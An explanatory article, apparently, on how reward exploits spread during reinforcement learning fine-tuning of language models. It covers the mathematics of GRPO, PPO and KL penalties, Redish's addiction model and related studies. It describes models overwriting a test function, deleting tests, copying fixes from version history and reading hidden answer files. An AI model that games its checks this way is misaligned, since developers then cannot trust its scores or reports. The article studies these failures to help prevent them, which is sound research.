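# How a discovered reward exploit amplifies itself during reinforcement learning fine-tuning

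## Reinforcement learning fine-tuning and reward exploits

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring program gives each answer a number (the reward), and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this stage to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and to improve performance in mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the result.

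A reward exploit, or reward hack, is an output that earns a high reward while failing the task the designers intended. The problem predates today's language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, many of them cases where a system satisfied its objective as written but not as intended. In language models, an exploit that appears in fewer than one in a thousand outputs before training can appear in most of them within a couple of hundred training steps.

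### A test that the model's own code can overwrite

The environment released with *Steering RL Training* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, is a small example of the problem. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with about four billion parameters, writes Python solutions to medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles. Each problem comes with a function, `run_tests()`, that contains the real test cases. The prompt mentions that a function with this name will evaluate the solution but does not include the function's code.

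The loophole is an ordinary coding mistake. The environment defines its `run_tests()` function before it runs the model's code, and in Python a later definition of a function replaces an earlier one. If the model's answer includes its own `run_tests()`, the environment calls that version, which may check nothing. *Steering RL Training* reports that, before any training on the task, Qwen3-4B replaced the function or tried to in 0.09% of its answers.

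*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the same loophole with a simple reward. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles, plus 3 points if it passes either the real tests or the model's own. A correct program therefore earns 3.5 points, but so does one that returns zero for every input and defines an empty `run_tests()`. A program that compiles, gives wrong answers and leaves the tests alone earns 0.5.

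Larger training runs have the same kind of exploitable flaw. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists deleting tests, special-casing the test inputs and exiting early with a success status among the known exploits of software-engineering environments. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training runs in which models took the finished fix from a project's version history or copied an existing implementation from a build directory. The developers removed those files, and they isolated and restored the test files so that the model's edits could not change the score.

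### Proxy reward, true reward and hackability

The proxy reward is the score used in training. The true reward measures what the designers wanted, and it is almost never available during training. In the LeetCode example, the proxy is the 3.5-point formula. The closest thing to a true reward is the result of the real tests, though even these only approximate whether the program is correct.

Proxies come in two main kinds. A verifier is an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with a known answer, that accepts or rejects an output. A reward model is a neural network that learns to score outputs from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the network is trained to score the preferred one higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that both discard information. A reward model reduces many human concerns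 to one number and can end up favouring an authoritative tone or neat formatting, because those features correlated with approval in its training data. A verifier checks the end result but not how the model reached it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A policy is a rule for choosing outputs; for a language model, it is the probability the model gives to each possible answer. Two reward functions are hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected score on the first reward and lowers it on the second. Suppose one policy solves 40% of the LeetCode problems honestly, and another solves none but overwrites the tests every time. The second policy scores higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true reward, so the two rewards are hackable.

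Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the second outcome twice as much. If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists as long as it chooses rooms without randomness. When policies may choose at random, with any probabilities, they prove that every pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable, except in the trivial cases where one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically.

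This is less damning than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies, including two that no training run would ever visit. Skalse and colleagues also make no assumption about the path that optimisation takes. Hackability therefore establishes that a proxy can go wrong, but whether training reaches that point, and how quickly, depends on the update rule.

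### One training step

Each step begins with sampling. In *Steering RL Training* the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a step uses 256 answers in all; each sampled answer is a rollout. At a starting rate of 0.09%, an exploit or an attempt at one turns up about once every four steps. The environment then scores every rollout, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, which is the reward it expected. What remains, sometimes after rescaling, is the advantage $\hat A$. Finally the algorithm changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

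$$\hat g = \text{average over rollouts of } \; \hat A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt})$ is the probability the model assigns to that output, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that increases this probability. The update makes the output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The next training step samples outputs from the updated model.

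The reward enters this formula only through $\hat A$, and nothing in the formula records how the rollout earned it. *Coding or Cheating?* notes that training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its intent, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

### Value, prediction error and advantage

The standard definitions treat an answer as a sequence of small decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The value of a state is the total reward that the current policy will collect from there on average, and $Q$ is the same quantity once the model has committed to a particular next token:

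$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[\text{future reward} \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[\text{future reward} \mid s_t, a_t].$$

The advantage of an action is the difference, $A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$: how much better this token is than the policy's usual behaviour. The prediction error compares what happened with what the value estimate led the algorithm to expect:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

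The prediction error is the reward just received, plus the estimated value of what follows, minus the value expected beforehand. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that if the value estimate is exact, the prediction error equals the advantage on average. They also show that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. A good baseline makes the update less noisy.

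On a hard problem where the model nearly always fails, the expected reward might be 0.5. A rollout that overwrites the tests earns 3.5, so the surprise is +3. If exploits become routine on that problem and the expected reward rises to 3.5, the same exploit produces a surprise of zero. Much of the disagreement about why exploits grow is about whether, and how soon, this baseline rises to match the exploit's reward.

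### Where PPO and GRPO get their baselines

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, for years the usual algorithm for training on human feedback. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict future reward, and builds the advantage from a weighted sum of prediction errors:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

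The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the sum effectively extends. PPO also clips the update. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one has moved more than, say, 20% in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with no restraint averaged −0.39. Each update's 20% is measured from where the previous update ended, so clipping does not limit the total change over many updates.

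A value model for a language model is expensive, because it is usually about as large as the model in training. It is also hard to fit when the reward arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the value model and samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer $i$, applied to every token in it, is

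$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO keeps PPO's clipping rule and changes only how the reward becomes an advantage. This matters for exploits because a value model has to learn what reward to expect and can lag behind, whereas GRPO computes its baseline afresh from the current group.

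To apply the formula to the running example, suppose that all 16 answers to a hard prompt compile, none solves the problem, and some overwrite the tests.

| Exploits among 16 answers | Group mean reward | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each failed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 2.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 3.31 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
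| 16 | 3.50 | 0 | – |

A lone exploit gets the largest advantage, and the advantage per exploit shrinks as exploits fill the group. *ExTra* (2026) explains that when every answer in a group earns the same reward, as when all 16 are exploits, all advantages are zero and the reward drives no update. If passing the tests were worth 300 points instead of 3, the advantages would be the same, though the group means would change, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale whenever a group contains only two reward levels. If some of the 16 answers had solved the problem honestly, they would have received the same advantage as the exploits in their group.

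The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a 2025 proposal removes the division because it gives extra weight to questions the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong. Removing it also weakens the signal from the rare correct answer to a hard question. It would weaken the signal from a rare exploit too. Without the division, the lone exploit in the first row has an advantage of 2.81.

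### The KL penalty

Most of these methods have an optional restraint on total drift. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they coincide. The KL penalty charges the model for its distance from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

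The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. In training on human feedback, PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, so it does not affect the advantages.

A rough sum shows how much protection this buys. Moving an exploit from 0.09% of answers to nearly all of them costs at least $\ln(1/0.0009) \approx 7$ units of KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the charge is about 0.28, against a gain of up to 3 reward points. In this plain form of the objective, $\beta$ would have to be above 0.4 before the exploit stopped paying. (GRPO rescales its rewards, so the exchange rate there is different.)

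A large KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ has drawbacks, because the penalty does not depend on whether an answer is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the penalty guarantees few exploits only if the reference model has few and the permitted distance from it is small. The penalty also limits useful changes. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), where training was reducing exploits on its own, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 cancelled the reduction and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty the most common guard against reward hacking, but notes that the teams behind the open-weight models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while the Kimi K2 team kept it.

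### Why does a rare exploit become the main behaviour?

Two measurements track an exploit's growth. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted outputs that are exploits, and onset is the training step at which exploits pass a stated share of rollouts, which Deng and colleagues set at half. Their figures are not directly comparable with those in *Steering RL Training* because they count a correct program as an exploit if it also contains a rigged `run_tests()`, while *Steering RL Training* puts such programs in a separate category.

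An exploit that beats the average gets a positive advantage, so some growth is expected. It is harder to explain why the exploit goes on to displace nearly everything else, even though honest solutions earn the same reward and the baseline rises as exploits become common. Amodei and colleagues expected in 2016 that an agent with an easy hack "won't be inclined to stop", and in passing compared the situation to addictive drugs.

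The addiction explanation develops that comparison using the neuroscientist David Redish's model of drug use, in which a reward keeps producing a positive prediction error however well the learner predicts it. In the sampling explanation, the model trains on its own outputs, so each exploit that an update reinforces leads to more exploits in later batches, even without a faulty prediction. In the learned-knowledge explanation, training teaches the model something general about what its evaluator fails to check, and the model applies that knowledge to other prompts.

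## The addiction explanation: a prediction error that learning cannot cancel

According to the addiction explanation, an exploit keeps producing a positive prediction error even after its reward has become routine, so reinforcement never ends. Amodei and colleagues make a weaker claim, that an agent will keep using an easy hack once it finds one, which concerned them for agents that run for a long time. This requires no special mechanism, because an agent that already gets the highest available reward has nothing better to switch to, even if its prediction error is zero. Their paper mentions drugs elsewhere, when it proposes penalising an agent for planning to overwrite its own reward function. A person would probably enjoy an addictive drug once they took it, but does not want to become an addict, so it makes sense to judge the plan beforehand. Neither passage explains why a hack would spread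 from a few rollouts to most of them. The addiction explanation relies on David Redish's model for that.

### How ordinary learning stops

Temporal-difference learning adjusts an estimate of value by its prediction error. In the notation of Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), an agent leaves state $S_k$ after a delay $d$, enters state $S_l$ and receives the reward $R(S_l)$. The error and the update are

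$$\delta = \gamma^d\,[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] - V(S_k), \qquad V(S_k) \leftarrow V(S_k) + \eta\,\delta.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The error here is the prediction error from the previous section, except that it discounts the reward as well as the value that follows it.

In the simplest case, one state always leads to a reward of 1.0, with nothing afterwards and no discounting. The state's value starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first reward produces an error of 1.0 and raises the value to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9, and after 50 rewards the error is about 0.005. The reward still arrives every time, but the agent has almost nothing left to learn from it. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, compares this to a soda machine that works as expected. The customer still enjoys the drink but has no reason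 to value the machine more.

Wolfram Schultz's team found that dopamine cells in the brain fire in bursts after a surprising reward but not after one that a cue has already predicted, as a prediction error would. Cocaine's chemical action raises dopamine directly. If dopamine carries the error, cocaine produces an error even when the user expected the drug.

### Redish's drug term

Redish represents that chemical effect with an extra term $D$ and replaces the ordinary error with

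$$\delta = \max\{\gamma^d\,[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] - V(S_k) + D(S_l),\; D(S_l)\}.$$

The error on receiving the drug equals $D$ plus the ordinary prediction error, or just $D$ if the ordinary error is negative. So it never falls below $D$, and each dose raises the value by at least $\eta D$.

In the main simulation, the drug has an ordinary reward of $R = 1.0$ and a drug term of only $D = 0.025$. The table uses these values in the one-state example above, again with a learning rate of 0.1. The last column keeps the drug term but removes the maximum.

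| Rewards received | Value, ordinary reward | Value, drug under Redish's rule | Value, drug without the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| 436 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 1.02 |

For the first 36 receipts, the drug is hardly distinguishable from an ordinary reward. After that, the value exceeds 1.0 and the ordinary error turns negative, so the maximum leaves only the drug term. This term adds 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 to the value per receipt, or one unit every 400 receipts, with no limit.

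The last column matters for any comparison with artificial agents. A bonus alone does not produce addiction, because a value function can converge to 1.025 as easily as to 1.0. Values keep growing only because the rule also discards the negative errors that would correct the overestimate. *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) likewise argues that without the maximum, the drug's value settles after a few learning steps, and long use looks no different from short use.

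Their own model stops the growth differently, by subtracting a slowly rising baseline, built mainly from a running average of reward, after taking the maximum. Once this baseline is at least as large as the drug term, the drug's value stops rising, so a learner with the right kind of baseline can cancel even Redish's drug term.

### What the model predicts about drug use

Redish's simulated agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the value it leads to. Suppose the alternative to the drug in the worked example is a natural reward with a settled value of 2. The agent then chooses the drug a third of the time after 36 receipts and 63% of the time after 1,000. Choice also depended on experience in Redish's simulations, which used competing rewards of different sizes. The agent was more likely to choose the drug in actions 750 to 1,000 than in actions 250 to 500, though at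 either stage it could still favor a large enough alternative.

The model also predicts that drug use becomes less sensitive to cost over time. In the simulation, choices of both kinds of reward fell as cost rose, but about half as steeply for the drug as for natural rewards (a slope of −0.8 against −1.5). The gap should widen with use, because the drug's learned value keeps growing while the cost stays fixed. Redish therefore concludes that paying people with vouchers to stay off a drug should work best early, before casual use has turned into addiction.

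Redish's model makes two further predictions that distinguish the drug term from a reward that is merely large. The first concerns blocking, a standard finding in animal learning. If a tone already predicts food and the experimenter then adds a light, the animal learns little about the light, because the food produces no prediction error. Cocaine always produces an error in the model, so a light added to a tone that already predicts cocaine should still gain value. The second prediction is that a drug should produce a dopamine signal both at the cue and at the drug itself, whereas with a natural reward the signal moves from the reward to the cue. Later animal experiments gave mixed results for these predictions.

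Redish called it "highly unlikely" that values really grow without bound, since the body adapts to repeated drug use. A variant of the model multiplies both $R$ and $D$ by $0.99^n$ after $n$ receipts, which keeps all values finite, and the simulations show similar behaviour. In the worked example, the drug term could then add at most 0.25 to the value over any number of receipts. A permanent bias that small could still decide a choice between two otherwise equal options, but it would not overcome a much better alternative.

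The later chapter by Redish mentions another interpretation of the growth in drug value. If the brain normalises its values, so that only their relative size matters, a drug value that keeps rising pushes all the others towards zero. This form of the analogy fits a language model best, because the model's probabilities over possible answers must sum to one. If an exploit keeps a positive advantage indefinitely, updates keep raising its probability, and the total probability of all other answers falls.

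### Can a learner have this problem without a drug?

A language model has no brain chemistry for an exploit to act on directly, so an exploit that overwrites the tests earns its 3.5 points through the same reward calculation as an honest solution. In that way, it is more like gambling than cocaine, and gambling is hard to explain with Redish's model. *Disordered gambling*, a review of research on behavioural addiction, notes that the model implies drugs have a power to addict that natural behaviours lack. Redish and colleagues later modelled gambling with a different mechanism. Wins raise the value of a situation, but losses lead the agent to classify it as a different situation, so they do not lower the original value.

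A better argument for extending the idea to artificial learners concerns how the learner represents its situation. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (Shimomura, Kato and Morita, 2021) simulates a chain of ten states, like the steps between leaving work and drinking a beer, that ends in an ordinary reward of 1. An agent that always moves forward learns the values correctly and has no prediction error at the goal. The simulation then makes the agent stay put with a probability of 75% at every step before the goal, like a person trying to resist.

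If each state has its own adjustable value, the estimates adapt and reaching the goal produces no error. The other version of the agent describes each state by one fixed number, its closeness to the goal under the old habit, and can adjust only a single multiplier shared by all ten states. Each hesitation lowers the multiplier and each arrival at the goal raises it. No multiplier fits every state, so these changes balance out while the values are still wrong, and reaching the goal keeps producing a large positive error. The error was still present after 25 repetitions, even though the simulation included no drug.

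A value model in language-model training could in principle have a similar defect. If its estimates depended on whether a program looks correct, it would predict about 0.5 points for a program that returns zero for every input, and a rigged `run_tests()` would then produce a prediction error of about +3 each time. Freezing the baseline at 0.5 would have the same effect. The analogy requires a specific reason like these why the expected reward cannot rise to match what the exploit earns. Whether the baselines in PPO and GRPO allow this is a separate question.

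### A drug seed in the game of Snake

The best-known attempt to apply Redish's model to artificial agents does not supply such a reason. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) trained agents to play Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid, grows when it eats, and dies if it hits a wall or its own body. They used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. A healthy seed gave $r_c = 20$ points and added one cell to the snake. A "drug" seed gave $k$ times as many points and added $u$ cells.

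They define addiction as choosing the drug for its immediate reward although it leads to a worse future. Compared with a healthy seed, the drug brings an extra $(k-1)\,r_c$ at once. Against this stands the discounted value of the future that the snake gives up. On an $n \times n$ board with a snake of initial length $L_0$, healthy seeds can bring at most $r_c(n^2 - L_0)$ points before the snake fills the board. If the immediate gain exceeds even that loss, the agent must prefer the drug, which gives the condition

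$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0.$$

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The paper also requires $k/u < 1$, so that the drug earns less than a healthy seed for each cell of length it adds. Without this requirement, eating drugs would be a good strategy.

The experiments used an 8 × 8 board, an initial length of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9. In the baseline, drug seeds brought neither reward nor growth. The first drug setting used $k = 1.5$ and $u = 4$, and the second used $k = 6$ and $u = 8$. Behzadan and colleagues trained agents 20 times in each setting, for up to 22,000 iterations, and ran the tests 100 times. Agents in both drug settings levelled off at clearly lower scores than the baseline agents. The $k = 6$ agents did better than the $k = 1.5$ agents because each drug seed gave more reward. In both drug settings, the agents ate slightly more drug seeds than healthy ones.

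### Why the Snake result is weak evidence

The drug in this experiment is an ordinary, large reward. It enters the Q-learning update in the same place as the reward for a healthy seed, and no term keeps the prediction error above a minimum. When an agent first eats a seed worth 120 points, the error is 120 points. With the learning rate from the earlier example, and ignoring future rewards, the error would fall to 0.6 after 50 seeds. The study's background section describes Redish's noncompensable error accurately, but the study does not implement it in the agents.

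The experiments also do not test the derived condition. Behzadan and colleagues report that $k = 6$ and $u = 8$ satisfy both requirements, but these values satisfy only the second, since 6/8 is less than 1. The first requires $(k-1)/0.9$ to exceed 60 on this board, which would take a $k$ above 55, and $k = 6$ gives only about 5.6. The workshop version (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2019) repeats the claim. Agents could still prefer the drug below the threshold, because the threshold is very conservative, but the theory does not guarantee it.

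The agents also showed little preference. The study reports that the difference between drug and healthy seeds was not significant, and suggests that the agents had settled into a balanced but poor strategy that more exploration could fix. Redish was not describing a compulsion that more exploration would cure.

The lower scores may have simpler causes. Drug seeds lengthened the snake by four or eight cells at a time, which makes a crash more likely, whereas the baseline's drug seeds did nothing. No run had seeds that lengthened the snake without giving extra reward, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the longer body.

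Discounting can also make the drug the correct choice for an agent that maximises discounted reward. Suppose a skilled snake eats a healthy seed now and another every five moves for ever. At a discount factor of 0.9 per move, that entire future is worth about 49 points now. A single drug seed at $k = 6$ is worth 120, even if the snake dies on the next move. The poor final score would then come from judging the snake on undiscounted points. Redish distinguished the 2004 model from this sort of account, the economists' theory of "rational addiction", in which a user who discounts the future maximises value and stays addicted. In Redish's model, the agent ends up turning down rewards that are larger by its own standards.

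The remaining result is that an agent can earn a large immediate reward while playing poorly overall. This is a real problem, but it is the general problem of a badly chosen proxy.

### "Addiction" in recent studies of language models

Two studies from 2026 apply the word "addiction" to language models, in a sense that doesn't require a lasting prediction error. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with the earlier games still in their context and the solution in a hidden file. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 such series. The models often needed several games to find the file, but once a model had read it, it was almost certain to read it again, which Roth and colleagues call addictive.

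The models' parameters did not change during these games, so reward updates cannot account for the repetition. A model that has found the file has its location in context and can go straight back to it. The comparison also partly reflects selection, because series that contain a hack come disproportionately from models and situations prone to hacking. The result shows that a hack, once found, can persist without reinforcement. It does not explain why hacks spread when training does change the parameters.

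Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, used reinforcement learning to train models in a synthetic environment that displays a payoff, such as an account balance. The trained models pursued the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task they hadn't been trained on. When the experimenters rewrote the display, the models followed the new version. Models trained only on harmless money tasks also gave up a safe action that they otherwise always took if a dashboard showed a payoff for an unsafe one. When Che and Wu hid the display, the models went back to the safe action.

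This looks more like addiction than the Snake result does, because a cue triggers the behaviour and the behaviour overrides other goals. But the learned-knowledge explanation also fits, because a model that had learned to do whatever raises the displayed number would act the same way, and would also stop when the number disappeared.

### What the analogy predicts for fine-tuning

The drug term cannot account for the start of an exploit's growth. At the initial rate in the LeetCode environment, 400 exploits would take roughly 1,700 training steps to accumulate, and exploits take over much sooner than that. The early rise happens because a rare exploit among failed answers earns a very large advantage. Similarly, in Redish's model the reward $R$ accounts for early use, and the drug term $D$ accounts for the later shift to compulsion. The analogy therefore makes distinctive predictions only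 about the period after the exploit's reward has become routine.

In that period, the exploit should keep a positive advantage even on prompts where the model nearly always exploits. It should also displace honest solutions that earn the same reward. Ordinary value learning favors neither, but a lasting extra prediction error on the exploit alone would make the model increasingly prefer it.

If the addiction explanation is right, a penalty or competing reward that is large enough to turn the model away from an exploit early in training should fail later, as vouchers should fail with long-term drug users in Redish's account. If the error is instead an ordinary one that learning can cancel, a penalty that makes the exploit earn less reward than an honest solution should work at any stage, as long as the model still produces some honest solutions for training to reinforce.

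The absence of blocking also has a counterpart in fine-tuning. Once some feature of a prompt reliably predicts that an exploit will be rewarded, an ordinary learner has no prediction error left to drive learning about other features. A learner with a noncompensable error would keep associating whatever other features were present with reward, so the exploit should spread to prompts that share only incidental features with the original ones.

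Taken at face value, the model implies that fixing the reward should remove the exploit much faster than training built it up. The floor under the error exists only when the drug arrives, so the ordinary rule applies again once the drug stops coming. In the worked example, a value of 3.41, built up over 1,000 deliveries of the drug, falls below 1.0 after the drug fails to arrive 12 times. Redish warns, however, that this simple decay is a poor model of how animals unlearn, since it does not capture how readily an old habit returns.

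## The sampling explanation: the model trains on what it already produces

The feedback loop in the sampling explanation starts with the first exploit, whereas Redish's drug term takes hundreds of rewards to make a difference. The loop is enough to explain why exploits grow rapidly on problems the model cannot solve. On problems it can solve, the same loop also reinforces honest solutions, so it is harder to explain why exploits would displace them.

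### Finding the exploit

An exploit that the model never samples has no effect on training. At the LeetCode environment's starting rate of 0.09%, the chance that a batch of 256 rollouts contains at least one exploit or attempt is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0009)^{256} \approx 0.21.$$

The chance of having seen an exploit is about 50% after three steps and about 95% after thirteen. Training runs last much longer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes runs of 200 or 400 steps with the same model, Qwen3-4B, and the same batch size, in environments where exploits emerge without prompting. Even if the rate stayed at 0.09%, 400 steps would contain about 92 exploits. An exploit ten times rarer would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once within about 130 steps.

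On problems the model cannot solve, over 99% of the 16-answer groups that contain an exploit at this rate contain exactly one. That exploit therefore gets the advantage calculated earlier, $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. In a group of 64 it would get $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.9. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt led to an earlier onset, as this predicts, although extra rollouts also give the model more chances to find the exploit.

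An exploit with zero probability can never grow. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) points this out for correct solutions, and the same mathematics applies to exploits. A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice growth depends on whether the exploit turns up before training ends. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, concludes that a systematic flaw is exploitable only if the model can reach whatever triggers it. The survey describes six models that first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the others hacked little or not at all.

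The starting rate therefore matters, but it does not alone determine when onset occurs. In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, a model with a higher initial exploit rate could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times.

### Growth when only the exploit pays

The simplest case is a problem that the model never solves honestly. Suppose the model can produce only two outputs, the exploit, with probability $p$ and reward 1, or a failed answer, with reward 0. Each output has one adjustable score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the two logits into probabilities.

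Plain policy gradient raises the exploit's logit at the rate $p(1-p)$, because the exploit appears with frequency $p$ and earns $1-p$ more than the average reward. It lowers the other logit at the same rate, so the gap between them grows at $2p(1-p)$. Each unit of that gap adds $p(1-p)$ to the exploit's probability, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2.$$

While $p$ is small, the exploit's probability grows at a rate close to $2p^2$, so doubling $p$ roughly quadruples the growth rate. The solution to this approximation, $p_0/(1-2p_0t)$, rises steeply as $t$ approaches $1/(2p_0)$, which is about 556 time units for $p_0 = 0.0009$.

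GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a very large group. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\,[p(1-p)]^{1.5},$$

and take-off comes near $1/\sqrt{p_0}$, or about 33 time units. Rad and colleagues derive the same law at half the speed, because they use one logit instead of two. The table gives the exact solutions of both equations, starting from 0.09%.

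| Exploit rate | Time, plain policy gradient | Time, advantages divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 508 | 23 |
| 10% | 555 | 31 |
| 50% | 562 | 33 |
| 90% | 569 | 36 |

These figures are only illustrative, because one time unit stands for a number of training steps that depends on the learning rate, and a language model does not have a separate logit for each strategy. The shape of the curve is more informative than the numbers. Under plain policy gradient, exploits make up less than 1% of answers for 90% of the time they take to reach half, and then grow from 10% to 90% in 13 time units. Someone watching the run would see almost no exploits and then a sudden takeover, although the growth rule never changed.

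Dividing by the standard deviation also reduces the delay caused by a low starting rate. If the exploit were ten times rarer at the start, it would take ten times as long to become common under the plain version, but only about three times as long under the standardised version.

The figure of 33 overstates the speed for realistic group sizes. It assumes that a rare exploit gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 33 at the starting rate, but in a group of 16 the advantage cannot exceed 3.9. Most groups at that stage also contain no exploit and produce no update. With groups of 16, the same calculation gives about 150 time units to reach half, which is still about four times faster than plain policy gradient.

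In both equations, growth approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1. The exploit stays dominant even without further positive error, because the model hardly ever samples anything else.

### What the KL penalty amplifies

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out where GRPO ends up when it includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The analysis ignores clipping and assumes that each round of training finds the best possible policy for that round's objective. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate on a prompt, the success rate $p_n$ after round $n$ satisfies

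$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right).$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the success rate ends up above the reference model's unless the reference rate was 0 or 1. "Success" means a reward of 1. The proof doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so it also covers exploits that earn this reward.

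The formula also shows how weak the restraint is. The exponential is smallest when $p_{n-1}$ is one half, at roughly $e^{2/\beta}$, which is nearly 500 million for $\beta = 0.1$. On a problem that the model cannot solve honestly, an exploit that starts at a probability of 0.09% would end up close to certain.

Mroueh tested the theory on correct answers rather than exploits. One pass of GRPO at $\beta = 0.1$ over GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, raised the average success rate of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate barely changed on questions where it started at zero. The final average is far below the near-certainty that the formula predicts for any question the model can sometimes answer. The model probably couldn't answer some questions at all, but a single pass of training in practice also moves it only part of the way to the optimum.

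*Wrong the Same Way* notes that the exact optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor, so the hacked share of accepted answers to that prompt does not change. But the overall hacked share can still rise steeply. Suppose there are two problems and the model exploits each 0.09% of the time. It solves the easy one honestly 20% of the time and never solves the hard one honestly. At the start, exploits make up 0.9% of all accepted answers. If training then brings acceptance to 100% on both problems, exploits still make up 0.45% of accepted answers to the easy problem, but they make up all the accepted answers to the hard one, so the overall hacked share rises to 50%.

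In this example, exploits have taken over only where there were no honest solutions to displace. A chart of the overall hacked share would look much the same if they had displaced honest solutions.

### When honest solutions earn the same reward

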